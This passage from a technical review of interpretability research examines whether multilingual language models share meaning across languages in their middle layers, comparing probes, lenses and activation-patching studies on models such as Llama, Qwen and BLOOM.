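For the other studies, readers have to infer from the models' names whether they are base or post-trained versions. Meta and Mistral add "Instruct" or "Chat" to the names of their post-trained models, so the plain names in Wu and colleagues and Tezuka and Inoue probably refer to base models. Aya Expanse is a post-trained model. DeepSeek and Qwen do the opposite for the models that Acevedo and colleagues tested. They add "Base" to the names of the base versions, so the plain names DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B refer to the post-trained versions. The best evidence on a very large model therefore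 probably comes from an instruct model.

Mistral-7B-v0.1 is the model most clearly identified as a base model. It is one of two models in which Doshi and colleagues measured Information Imbalance between English and Polish and between English and Romanian. The results for Mistral and for plain Llama 3, Llama 2 and BLOOM make it unlikely that instruction tuning creates the overlap in general, but they don't show whether tuning strengthens or weakens it. Liu and Niehues measured retrieval in the instruct version of Llama 3 8B, while Wu and colleagues and Tezuka and Inoue used other measures on what was probably the base version, so the heights of their curves aren't comparable.

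### Languages with less training data

Liu and Niehues measured retrieval accuracy in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 across 1,190 language directions. Average accuracy was highest in the middle layers, but even there it stayed below 50%. Accuracy for low-resource languages was less than half the overall average. Llama 3 did better than Qwen 2.5.

The average depends heavily on which languages it includes. Liu and Niehues also reported accuracy for the languages in two of their tasks, this time averaged over layers as well as language pairs:

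| Languages | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 9 translation languages, including German, Russian and Chinese | 51.5% | 36.5% |
| 20 slot-filling languages, including Welsh, Javanese and Swahili | 39.1% | 21.4% |

In Qwen 2.5, accuracy was 0% for many low-resource languages. A study that compared only English with Chinese or German would miss this, so a claim that a model "shares meaning across languages" may apply to only some of the languages it can process.

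The hidden states may have something in common even when accuracy is 0%, because the correct translation has to rank first among 997 candidates. A model that usually ranked it tenth could still score 0%. Averaging over badly split words may also lower the score. Liu and Niehues suspect that this problem is why their training method brought smaller gains to languages with non-Latin scripts.

Acevedo and colleagues tested whether a language's overlap with English is related to the amount of text available in that language. For each of 12 languages, they compared the lowest Information Imbalance from English in any layer of Qwen3 8B with the language's share of web content. Without Chinese, the correlation was −0.86, so languages with more web content tended to overlap more with English. With Chinese, it was −0.56 and no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.06).

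The researchers give two good reasons to treat Chinese as an exception: their source probably underestimates the amount of Chinese web content, and Qwen3's Chinese developer probably trained it on a lot of Chinese text. But they excluded Chinese after seeing that it was an outlier, and the remaining 11 languages are a small sample. The sentences also came from two collections, one of books and one from a translation competition, so differences in the texts may have affected the results. The researchers describe the finding as correlational.

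*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports a similar difference in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The researchers gave the models mathematics problems and compared the hidden state at the end of the reasoning in each language with the corresponding English one. High-resource languages were closer to English across layers and at different stages of the reasoning. This similarity may be partly due to the models having reached similar points in a solution, so the comparison differs from one between translated sentences.

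The effect of the amount of training data is hard to isolate in natural languages, since languages with little text often also differ from English in grammar or script. Doshi and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing pairs of languages. Each sentence starts as a single abstract symbol. Rules replace it with two lower-level symbols, then replace each of those with two more, and so on down to the tokens. The two languages share the rules for the upper levels, which stand for meaning, but have separate rules and symbols for the lower levels, so a sentence and its translation differ only in the lower levels.

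The researchers trained small transformers on these languages. As they increased the rarer language's share of a fixed total number of sentences, the overlap in the middle layers rose steadily. Less data can therefore reduce overlap even when nothing else about the language differs.

Over the range tested, the lowest Information Imbalance was roughly proportional to the rarer language's share raised to the power −0.5, so a tenfold increase in the share would multiply the imbalance by about 0.32. For Acevedo and colleagues' natural languages, the exponent was about −0.2, so a tenfold increase in web content would multiply it by about 0.63. A weaker relationship is to be expected here because web content is only a rough guide to what a model saw in training.

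### Related and distant languages

In Tezuka and Inoue's measurements, Dutch and Italian overlapped more with English than Japanese and Korean did. The overlap peaked in the middle layers for all four languages, and the pattern was similar in the three models.

The researchers also reduced the hidden states to two dimensions and plotted them. Japanese and Korean started far from English, came closer to it by the middle layers without merging completely, and separated again near the output. Dutch and Italian were close to English even in the first and last layers. Two dimensions show only a small part of a hidden state, but the distances between the languages' averages, which Tezuka and Inoue calculated from the full vectors, changed similarly across the layers.

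Dutch and Italian are close to English in the first layers, which suggests that some of their overlap comes from the written words. They use the same alphabet as English and have many similar words, so their sentences can share tokens with English sentences. Japanese and Korean sentences share far fewer. Comparing these four languages therefore can't separate the effects of ancestry, grammar, script and vocabulary, or rule out the effect of differences in the amount of training data.

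Hungarian raises a similar problem in Acevedo and colleagues' results. In DeepSeek-V3, the curves for Spanish, Italian, German, French and Dutch were very close together, while Hungarian had less overlap at its peak. But Hungarian was both the only language outside the Indo-European family and the one with the least online content. In the larger comparison with Qwen3 8B, the non-Indo-European languages tended to have less overlap, but the only ones besides Chinese were Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish, which Acevedo and colleagues considered too few for a firm conclusion.

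Doshi and colleagues ran a cleaner test with the invented languages, varying how many levels the two languages shared while keeping the total number the same. Languages that shared more levels overlapped more in the middle layers, even though their vocabularies had no symbols in common. Structural similarity can therefore increase overlap without shared words. How much it contributes in natural languages remains unclear, because their structure is much less regular and related languages usually share vocabulary too.

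### What a middle-layer peak shows

A peak in these measures shows that the model arranges sentences by some property that translation preserves. If two English sentences have similar hidden states in the middle layers, their Chinese translations tend to have similar hidden states too. The most obvious such property is meaning, but translations also share a topic and usually the same names and numbers. When the candidate sentences are unrelated to each other, these might be enough to find the right translation, even if the hidden states didn't capture who did what to whom.

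Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap and Information Imbalance don't require a shared space, so they can detect a match even between two separate models. Acevedo and colleagues found one between English in Llama 3 and Hungarian in DeepSeek-V3. Doshi and colleagues trained a separate transformer on each of their invented languages, and the overlap between the two models had a middle-layer peak much like the one within a single bilingual model.

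The curves from Tezuka and Inoue and from Acevedo and colleagues could therefore come from a model in which each language has its own region and every region is arranged in the same way. The cosine gaps of Wu and colleagues and the retrieval scores of Liu and Niehues are better evidence of a shared space, although neither rules out a constant shift between languages.

Doshi and colleagues call a matching arrangement "similarity" and use "alignment" only for shared coordinates. To test for alignment, they trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads information from hidden states) to identify one of the shared upper-level symbols in language A, then applied it to language B without retraining. If the two languages store the symbol in the same coordinates, the probe should work for both.

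Whether it did depended on how often the training data mixed the languages. Doshi and colleagues replaced parts of sentences in one language with their equivalents in the other, with a probability they called *ε*. When *ε* was zero, more training data produced more similarity, but the probe still didn't carry over well. When *ε* was above zero, the probe did carry over once there was enough data. The number of sentences needed, *P*, followed

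*P ∝ 1 / ε*

because the model sees about *εP* examples that connect the two languages. Reducing the mixing from 10% to 1% would therefore require ten times as many sentences for the same alignment.

This result may underestimate how far models trained on natural text use the same coordinates for different languages. The invented languages had no vocabulary in common, so mixed sentences were the only link between them. Natural languages share names, numbers and loanwords, and web pages often mix languages. Either could help a model use the same coordinates without deliberate mixing. The experiment does show that a peak in neighbour overlap isn't enough to establish that a model uses the same coordinates.

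The middle layers can contain language-specific information even when overlap between languages peaks there. Doshi and colleagues' theory explains why this information should occur alongside shared information. To predict the next token as well as possible in their invented languages, a model has to work upwards from the tokens to the shared levels, then back down to a token. In the middle it has computed the shared symbols but still needs the lower-level information for the way down, so the overlap peaks without becoming perfect.

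The theory implies that if hidden states carry older, language-specific information forward, removing whatever a linear formula can predict from the previous layer should leave mostly new information, with more overlap between languages. Doshi and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B, with English–Polish and English–Romanian sentences from the European Parliament. Overlap increased in most layers. The original hidden states therefore seem to contain shared information that language-specific information partly masks in similarity measurements.

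Acevedo and colleagues compared English with other languages in both directions. In most of the early and late layers of DeepSeek-V3, English hidden states predicted the neighbours of the other languages better than the reverse. Around the peak in similarity, the two directions were about equal. This makes it less likely that the middle layers represent English fully and other languages as poorer copies of it, at least for the European languages tested. The hidden states could still differ, since each language could have some information that the other lacks.

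### Overlap and transfer between languages

Similarity measurements alone can't show that later layers use what the languages have in common, because two hidden states could match in coordinates that don't affect the output. Wu and colleagues, and Tezuka and Inoue, therefore also altered hidden states or switched off neurons, which changed the models' output. Liu and Niehues began by comparing their measurements with task results, and found a correlation between overlap and transfer.

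The researchers fine-tuned the instruct versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on slot filling, which means picking out details such as the time and date from a command like "wake me up at five am this week". They used training data in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, and also tested the models on other languages. Languages with higher retrieval accuracy in the middle layers before this fine-tuning tended to have better results after it, with a correlation of 0.56 for Llama 3 and 0.70 for Qwen 2.5.

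Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in results that a straight-line relationship with retrieval accuracy would account for, about 31% for Llama 3 and 49% for Qwen 2.5. The relationship is substantial but leaves at least half of the variation unexplained. The number of languages is unclear because the paper gives 25 additional test languages in one place and 15 in another. A correlation of 0.56 would be significant at the reported 1% level with 25 languages but not with 15.

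The correlation between retrieval accuracy and task results might not be causal. A language with plenty of pretraining text is likely to do well on both, even if neither affects the other. Good tokenization could also raise both. Liu and Niehues took the correlation as a reason to train models for more overlap, which is a better test of causation, and transfer improved modestly.

Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) give a reason to expect mixed results from training that brings translations closer together. They found that the parameter changes that would do this are often almost unrelated to those that would improve performance on a task, and concluded that overlap alone is not enough to judge how well a skill will transfer between languages. A change in overlap after instruction tuning would therefore not reliably indicate a change in transfer.

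## Whether middle layers still carry the identity of the language

Every layer has to carry some information about which language the model should continue in, but it is less obvious how clear this information is or how much of the hidden state it takes up. Several studies have found that the language remains easy to identify in the middle layers, which some researchers see as evidence against a space shared between languages there.

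### Classifiers for language identity

The standard method is a probe, a classifier that predicts the language from a hidden state at one layer. Researchers label each hidden state with its language, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. A linear probe scores each language with a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates and predicts the language with the highest score.

Martins and Dunn trained a linear probe on each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B to identify a sentence's language, using 5,000 sentences in each of about 200 languages. They averaged the hidden states over each sentence's tokens. The probes' F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.91 in the first layer and 0.88 in both the middle and last layers. Random guessing would score about 0.005.

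Writing systems explain part of this. The probe identified Thai, the only language in the collection written in Thai script, almost perfectly at every layer. It scored only about 0.75 for Hindi, which it confused with other languages written in Devanagari. But script can't explain the scores of about 0.95 for Portuguese and Spanish, which share an alphabet and much of their vocabulary.

Martins and Dunn also tested 400,000 European Parliament sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French to see which language's average each was closest to. In the first, middle and last layers, 98% or 99% of the sentences were closest to their own language's average. The researchers concluded that language is the main factor organizing the hidden states, even in the middle layers.

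That conclusion is too strong because, as in the earlier two-coordinate example, sentences can pass this test and still have their translations as nearest neighbours. Let *p* and *s* be the Portuguese and Spanish averages, scaled to length 1. A sentence vector *x* has a higher cosine similarity with *p* than with *s* whenever

*x · (p − s) > 0*

The result depends only on the sentence's position along *p − s*, one direction in a 2,048-dimensional space. Martins and Dunn accept that their results don't rule out language-independent concepts in the same layers.

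In another experiment, they collected 70 sentences that are spelled identically in Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). They put an unmistakably Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence in front of each one, and compared the ambiguous sentence's hidden states with and without it. The ambiguous sentence's tokens were the same both times, so any change had to come from the context. The hidden states moved towards the language of the added sentence, but less in the first and last layers than in between. The information about language in the middle layers evidently doesn't come only from spelling.

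Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, tested more models but fewer languages. They trained probes on all 268 layers of six models to identify whether a sentence was in English, Spanish, French, German or Chinese, and report accuracy above 90% in every layer after the embedding.

The detailed results support this for most of the models. Averaged over layers and languages, the probe's accuracy was between 92.9% and 96.2% for five models, but 85.5% for GPT-OSS-20B. For Chinese, its accuracy on GPT-OSS-20B averaged 71.6% and dropped to 59.2% in the last layer. Chinese should be the easiest of the five languages to recognize, so a problem with the probe seems at least as likely as a real loss of information. A more flexible, nonlinear probe averaged 80.1% on the same Chinese hidden states.

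In *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2026) found that probes identified the language with close to 20% accuracy before the first layer, which is chance for five languages. After one layer, accuracy rose by an average of 73.5 to 80.7 percentage points, depending on the model. This rise may be due to the choice of token rather than a sudden separation of the languages. Kim and Lee used only the final token, whose vector depends only on the token itself until attention has run once. If most inputs end with the same token, no probe could do better than chance before the first layer.

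### Why some curves rise and others dip

Basirat (2025), in *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models*, found a much stronger effect of depth, as well as a difference between types of model. The data were 1,000 parallel sentences in each of 21 languages. The probe, a small neural network, had to identify the language from the hidden state of a single token. Basirat reported usable information rather than accuracy:

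*usable information = 1 − H(language | hidden state) / H(language)*

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Usable information is 0 if the hidden state doesn't help the probe and 1 if it removes all uncertainty. With 21 equally common languages, a probe that always gave the correct language a probability of 0.5 would score 1 − ln 2 / ln 21, or about 0.77.

In BLOOM 1.7B and mGPT 1.3B, both decoder-only models, usable information rose from the early layers to the late ones without a dip in the middle. In mBERT and XLM-R, it was highest near the second layer, fell through the middle and recovered only near the output. These two are encoder-only models, an older type that attends to text in both directions and learns by filling in hidden words. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Its probe also used one token per sentence.

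Using single tokens probably explains why these curves start low in decoder-only models while Martins and Dunn's starts high. A comma or the name "Maria" doesn't identify a language until attention has added information from the context. An average over the sentence combines evidence from all its tokens, so it can identify the language from the first layer on.

| Study | Models | Vector | Separability in the middle layers |
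|---|---|---|---|
| Martins and Dunn | Llama 3.2 1B | Average over the sentence | Nearly as high as in the first layer |
| Kim and Lee | Six decoder-only models | Final token | High from the first layer on, with exceptions |
| Basirat | BLOOM 1.7B, mGPT 1.3B | Each token | Higher than in the early layers, lower than in the late ones |
| Basirat | mBERT, XLM-R | Each token | Lower than near either end |

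The training task might explain why BLOOM and XLM-R differ, since Basirat treated both models the same way when choosing the token. A decoder-only model like BLOOM has to predict the next token at every position, so it needs information about the language at every position. Training scores an encoder-only model like XLM-R only on the masked tokens, which may let it drop some of this information at other positions. The models also differ in size and training data, so this is only a plausible explanation.

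In BLOOM and mGPT, usable information was much lower for languages missing from the training data, though it still rose with depth. The languages that the models knew better were therefore more separate from other languages. In the similarity measurements, however, languages with more text tended to overlap more with English. Both results could be true if a model with more data learns the meanings that a language shares with others and also learns to recognize the language itself.

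### A few directions for language

The two-coordinate example combines high separability with high overlap by giving language and meaning separate directions. Chang and colleagues examined whether XLM-R's hidden states have this structure, using 88 languages. For each language, they found the directions in which its hidden states vary most, typically about 335 out of 768. They then projected one language's hidden states onto another language's directions and measured how much the model's predictions worsened.

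The predictions became only moderately worse, especially in the middle layers, if the states kept their own average, but much worse if they also had to fit around the other language's average. In layers 6 to 11 of 12, the difference between two languages' sets of directions was equivalent on average to a rotation of less than five degrees. The languages' states therefore varied in nearly the same ways around different averages. The directions that best separated the languages also stayed almost the same from layer 5 to layer 9, so these layers seem to change the states mainly along other directions and leave the information about the language in place.

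However, XLM-R is an encoder-only model, and Basirat's results suggest that this type handles language differently. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Lopo, Habibi and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test for decoder-only models because it measures overlap and separability in the same layers of Qwen2.5 0.5B. It uses two classifiers, a linear probe and *k*-nearest neighbours (kNN). The linear probe can give weight to a few directions and ignore the rest. kNN assigns each sentence the most common language among the sentences closest to it, so its result depends on every direction.

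If language occupies only a few directions, these classifiers should behave differently in the middle layers. The linear probe should do almost as well as before. The kNN classifier should get worse, because more of a sentence's neighbours should be translations of it. This is what Lopo and colleagues found:

| Qwen2.5 0.5B | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between translations | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
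| Linear probe, F1 on FLORES-200 | 94.2% | 91.8% | 92.5% |
| kNN, F1 on FLORES-200 | 83.7% | 55.3% | 71.7% |

The cosines have no baseline, so anisotropy may have raised the middle-layer cosine. Anisotropy can't easily explain the drop in kNN, because adding the same component to every vector leaves the distances between them unchanged. The results on a second collection, NTREX-128, were almost the same in the first two layers.

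A kNN score of 55% is far above chance for about 200 languages. In the middle of this model, many sentences have neighbours mostly from their own language, so the language directions are not negligible. Qwen2.5 0.5B lies between weak alignment and strong alignment, where a sentence's translation is closer to it than any unrelated sentence. Lopo and colleagues also tested LaBSE, a model trained explicitly to bring translations together at the last layer. There, the kNN score fell to 3.9% and the linear probe's to 70.9%, so enough information remained to identify the language most of the time.

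Individual directions inside Llama 3.2 1B, the model that Martins and Dunn tested, show a similar mixture. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned list. The middle layers contained both language-specific and shared features, since features that responded to a single language were mostly in the middle and late layers, while those shared by 9 to 15 languages were mostly in the early and middle layers. In *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues propose that a small set of coordinates, in the same positions from the middle layers to the last, controls the switch to the output language.

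One of Basirat's results seems hard to fit into this picture. In BLOOM and mGPT, the hidden states of other languages diverged more from the English ones in the middle layers than in the early ones. Basirat measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares whole distributions rather than pairs of translations. For two bell-shaped distributions of equal width along one direction, it is:

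*KL = (difference between the averages)² / (2 × variance)*

If English and Finnish hidden states each vary very little along a language direction, even a small gap between their averages produces a very large divergence. In the two-coordinate example, where sentences in one language don't vary at all along the language axis, the divergence would be infinite even if every sentence's nearest neighbour were its translation. Basirat's result is therefore compatible with high overlap but isn't evidence for it.

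The idea of separate directions explains how translations can be similar in layers where a probe still identifies the language. It doesn't predict how far apart the languages will be in a given model, or why the language becomes easier to identify with depth in BLOOM but harder to identify in the middle of XLM-R.

### Reading words out of the middle layers

Probes show which language a hidden state came from, but some researchers have asked a different question: which language's words is the hidden state closest to producing? The simplest readout, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix *U* to a hidden state *h* from an earlier layer as if it came from the last one:

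*p = softmax(U h)*

The model's usual final normalization comes first. The result is the prediction the model would make if its remaining layers did nothing.

Wendler and colleagues' 2024 study of Llama 2 made this method central to the debate. The model's pretraining data were 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. The researchers had it translate words into Chinese, repeat Chinese words and fill gaps in Chinese sentences. Each correct Chinese answer and its English equivalent were single tokens, so they could track the probability of each from layer to layer.

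When the 80-layer Llama 2 70B translated into Chinese, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability in the first 40 layers. The English word dominated from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word dominated in the last ten layers. For the French word "fleur", the logit lens showed "flower" before the Chinese 花. The same pattern appeared in the two smaller Llama 2 models and in the gap-filling task.

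Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers of Llama 2 work in a "concept space" rather than translating everything into English. In their account, English words score highest in these layers because the concepts lie closer to English than to other languages. They calculated how closely the hidden states lined up with the vectors in *U*, relative to how closely those vectors lined up with each other. This figure stayed at around 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30%. Before layer 70, most of a hidden state lay in directions that hardly affect the logit lens but could still matter to later layers, which fits their proposal.

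Vocabulary may also contribute to English's lead. When Llama 2 repeated Chinese words, each of which had its own token, the probability of the Chinese answer rose alongside that of the English one. In German, French and Russian, where many of the words need several tokens, the English answer rose first even when the model was only repeating words.

A further problem is that earlier layers may not store information in the form that *U* expects. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, its output was uninterpretable before layer 21. The paper's solution, the tuned lens, first converts the hidden state with a formula learned separately for each layer:

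*p = softmax(U (A h + b))*

Here *A* and *b* are chosen to bring the prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. The tuned lens's predictions are more accurate than the logit lens's and closer to the last layer's.

This accuracy is a disadvantage when the question is about English. Suppose a middle hidden state represents the concept of a flower plus a marker for Chinese output, and the nearest token in *U* is "flower". The logit lens can show "flower", which makes the state look too English. The tuned lens can learn to combine the concept with the marker and show 花, which makes the state look too much like the final answer. Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens because its training would "optimize away" the signal they were looking for.

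### Whether English is a pivot

In machine translation, a pivot is an intermediate language. For example, a system might translate Estonian into English, then English into Thai. The claim that language models "think in English" can mean that they use English as a pivot internally or, as Wendler and colleagues proposed, that they work with concepts biased towards English.

Basirat found little evidence of a pivot in either sense. In the middle layers of BLOOM and mGPT, the hidden states for other languages moved away from the English ones, whereas they should move closer if the models processed those languages through English. However, English made up a much smaller share of both models' training data than of Llama 2's, and both models were small. Basirat could also have missed a bias towards English in the remaining directions, because KL divergence is so sensitive to small shifts.

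Qian and Scherrer provide the most recent evidence, from the 34-layer base model Gemma 3 4B. They used activation patching, copying a hidden state from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes. They copied the last token's hidden state from a translation prompt the model handled well into one it handled badly, one layer at a time.

Copying the hidden state at around layer 16 from a prompt that asked for English switched most outputs to English. This worked just as well with a hidden state from an unrelated sentence, so the signal didn't depend on content. Content began to transfer one layer later. In a reading-comprehension test, copying the hidden state from a correctly answered version of the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. The choice among other target languages was settled only at layer 24. The same order appeared in Qwen3.5 9B and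 Llama 3.1 8B, though at different layers.

Qian and Scherrer found that the English signal appears before the sentence's content and that later layers can override it. The signal seems more like a default setting for the output language than evidence that the model translates the sentence into English before processing it, because a translation should bring the content with it. However, their method covers only the last token, and the hidden states of other tokens could have contained the content earlier. The result is therefore better evidence of how the model prepares its answer than of how it understands the question.

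The default also depends on the model. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to Qwen-3 and to two models adapted to Japanese, Swallow and CAT-Thinking. Qwen-3 shifted to English tokens in an earlier layer than the other two. In the last few layers, Swallow also shifted to English, while CAT-Thinking shifted to non-English tokens. The paper could not separate Japanese from Chinese, which share many characters, and it treats the logit lens as suggestive rather than causal evidence.

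### Different readouts of the same hidden states

Studies of the pivot question differ in both models and methods, so it is hard to tell which of these differences explains their disagreements. Bayazit and colleagues addressed this by applying three readouts to the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages: the logit lens, the tuned lens, and a geometric probe from *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Shani and Basirat, 2025).

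The geometric probe treats each language as a cloud of points in the hidden states of a layer. It describes the cloud by its centre and its spread in each direction, and then calculates how likely a new hidden state *h* would be in each cloud:

*q(language) = p(h | language) / sum of p(h | other) over all candidate languages, including this one*

To make the lenses' results comparable, Bayazit and colleagues generated short continuations from each layer and used a separate classifier to identify the language of each continuation. They took hidden states from the middle of the prompt. One set of prompts consisted of exam questions in ten languages other than English, so any English in the results had to come from the model or the readout.

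The logit lens consistently indicated much more English than the geometric probe, especially at relative depths from 0.5 to 0.75. In Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens still showed a strong English signal at these depths, while the geometric probe already favoured the language of the question. The tuned lens also favoured that language, but this may only reflect its training to match the final output. The readouts measure different things, so a hidden state can lie in the cluster of Turkish hidden states and still be closer to English tokens than to Turkish ones.

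The geometric probe also indicated mixing between languages much earlier in the network. Bayazit and colleagues measured this by dominance, the probability of the most likely language. High dominance means that a hidden state clearly belongs to one cloud, and low dominance means that it could belong to several. The four models they discuss in most detail had different patterns:

| Model | Accuracy on multilingual exam questions | Dominance from layer to layer (geometric probe) | When the top language is not the prompt's |
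|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.7% | Drops near the start, recovers from the middle on | English or another language |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.8% | High in almost every layer | Not described in detail |
| Aya 23 8B | 40.1% | Drops near the start, recovers from the middle on | English for a limited range of layers |
| Apertus 8B | 53.1% | Low until a late rise | Almost always a language other than English |

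In OLMo 2, languages stay in separate regions throughout the layers, while in Apertus they mix until the late layers. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that a model's multilingual ability doesn't determine this pattern by itself. Apertus was trained on much more multilingual data than OLMo 2, but languages also mix in the early layers of Llama 2, which is even weaker than OLMo 2 on the multilingual exam questions.

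Separate directions for language and meaning also only partly explain the difference between OLMo 2 and Apertus. The language component could be large in OLMo 2 and small in Apertus, but this doesn't explain why the sizes would differ. Translations could still have something in common in OLMo 2, even though its languages are separated. The languages could occupy distant regions with the same internal arrangement, which would give a high score on CKA or mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. Bayazit and colleagues did not measure the similarity of parallel sentences, so their results don't show whether this happens.

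Likewise, the middle layers of Apertus may still carry the identity of the language despite their low dominance. The geometric probe learned each cloud from at most 100 prompts and discarded the lowest-variance directions, which together held 2% of the variance. If some of those directions separated the languages, a linear probe trained on the full hidden states could still classify the languages almost perfectly, even with heavily overlapping clouds. The middle layer of Qwen2.5 0.5B is an example, since kNN did much worse there than the linear probe.

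Bayazit and colleagues found that the curves for science, social science, and arts and humanities questions were similar within each model. The number of candidate languages had more effect than the subject matter. Dominance was generally lower with 21 languages than with 9, as expected when the probability is divided among more options. Absolute values from studies with different sets of languages are therefore not comparable. The researchers also point out that there is no known correct answer to compare the readouts with, so they can show that the readouts disagree but not which is right.

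The disagreement persisted throughout pretraining. Bayazit and colleagues compared ten checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) for both OLMo 2 and Apertus, ranging from about 210 billion to 4 trillion tokens. In OLMo 2, the geometric probe showed clearly separated languages at the first checkpoint, while dominance according to the logit lens took another 20% to 30% of training to settle. The logit lens also increasingly placed prompts in the wrong language with high confidence, which the geometric probe rarely did.

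In Apertus, both readouts changed sharply between about 20% and 40% of the way through training, after which dominance in the late layers reached about 0.9. The two readouts still seldom gave the same dominant language. In both models, most of the changes were in the late layers, so the contrast between OLMo 2's separated middle layers and Apertus's mixed ones seems to date from roughly the first 5% of pretraining. The changes during pretraining were considerably larger than the differences between base and instruct versions of the same models.

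## Whether the overlap affects what a model does

Researchers have run experiments to test whether the overlap affects a model's answers, because similarity measurements and the correlation with transfer that Liu and Niehues found cannot show this. Some replaced a hidden state from one language with one from another and recorded how the output changed. Others trained models to represent languages more similarly and checked whether performance improved.

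### Swapping one hidden state during a translation

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching on word translation in Llama 2 7B, whose 32 layers they numbered from 0 to 31. Each prompt gave five translated words as examples and a sixth word for the model to translate. In one pair of prompts, the source prompt asked for the Italian word for a book, given the German one, and the target prompt asked for the Chinese word for a lemon, given the French one. Both ended with the opening quotation mark of the missing answer. The experiment had four steps:

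1. Run the source prompt and save the last token's hidden state after one layer.
2. Run the target prompt up to the same layer and overwrite its last token's hidden state with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and record the probabilities of "lemon" and "book" in Chinese and Italian.
4. Repeat this for every layer and for 200 pairs of prompts.

| Layer of the swap | Most probable answer | What the copied state supplied |
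|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | Neither language nor concept |
| 12–16 | limone ("lemon" in Italian) | The output language |
| 17–31 | libro ("book" in Italian) | The output language and the concept |

The middle row shows that language and concept can be separated. At layer 12, the last token's hidden state already determines the output language but doesn't yet contain the word to translate. The later layers still get that word from the target prompt through attention, so the model translates "lemon" into Italian, although neither prompt specifies that translation.

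The fourth combination, "book" in Chinese, never became likely, because any state of the prompt's last token that contained the concept also contained the instruction to write Italian. To produce it, Dumas and colleagues moved the swap to the last token of the word to be translated, and overwrote its hidden state at the chosen layer and all later ones. The model then gave the Chinese word for "book" with high probability if the swap started at any layer from 0 to 15. Starting later didn't work, because the state of the prompt's last token already contained the concept.

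These results still allow two explanations. The model might have one representation of "book" for all languages, or a separate one for each language and a separate route for translating between each pair. To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the same concept in five input languages. If each state is the sum of a shared concept part *c* and a language part *lᵢ*, the average is:

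*(1/5) × sum of (c + lᵢ) = c + average of lᵢ*

Averaging states across languages preserves the concept. The average made the correct Chinese word more probable than a state from a single language did. If concept and language were inseparable, the model should have been unable to translate from the average. Averaging over different example words within one language pair brought no such gain, so the benefit came from mixing languages.

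One of the five input languages was Chinese, the language of the answer, which may account for part of the gain. In another experiment, which avoids this problem, the researchers averaged the states of a word in Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish and had the model write a French dictionary definition from the result. The definitions were about as close to real ones as those the model wrote when given the French word. Averaging could also work if the languages had separate representations, provided that later layers respond to each one in proportion to its strength. The evidence that concepts can be separated from languages is therefore clearer than the evidence for a single shared representation.

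Averaging across languages also helped in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. The stage where only the language transfers was less distinct in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, so the two kinds of information probably appear closer together in those models. The order may also depend on the task, because Dumas and colleagues mention a parallel study of factual recall that found the opposite order. They tested simple concepts that can be drawn, and did not test words without a close equivalent in other languages.

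Qian and Scherrer's experiments with whole sentences agree only in part. These are the relative depths at which each signal first transferred in their three base models:

| Model | Switch to English | Content | Choice between related languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.75 |

In Llama 2, by contrast, Italian had already replaced Chinese at a depth of about 0.4. The length of the output may explain this difference. Dumas and colleagues scored only the next token, whereas Qian and Scherrer let the model write a full translation, and each new token could attend to a prompt that still named the original language. Their swaps were also less reliable when the target was not English. In Gemma, at best 44% of outputs switched from Khmer to Chinese, 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian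 to Russian.

Qian and Scherrer also checked that content transfers, using pairs of prompts with the same target language so that a language switch couldn't affect the score. At layer 17 of Gemma, a hidden state from a good translation of the same sentence improved the output slightly, and one from a different sentence made it worse. A general signal to translate well would have helped in both cases.

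### Questions that a model gets right only in English

If the overlap helps a model answer questions, it should be weaker for the questions that the model gets wrong. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can you map it to English?*, using multiple-choice questions with parallel versions in different languages. The questions covered 24 languages besides English and three tasks: reading comprehension, choosing the ending of a story, and identifying a cause or effect.

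Their measure, the Discriminative Alignment Index (DALI), gives each question a score of 0 or 1 at each layer. Let *eᵢ* be the last token's hidden state for the English question text followed by answer option *i*, and *fᵢ* the same for the other language. The score is 1 if every option is closer to its own translation than to the translation of another option:

*cos(eᵢ, fᵢ) > cos(eᵢ, fⱼ) for every j ≠ i*

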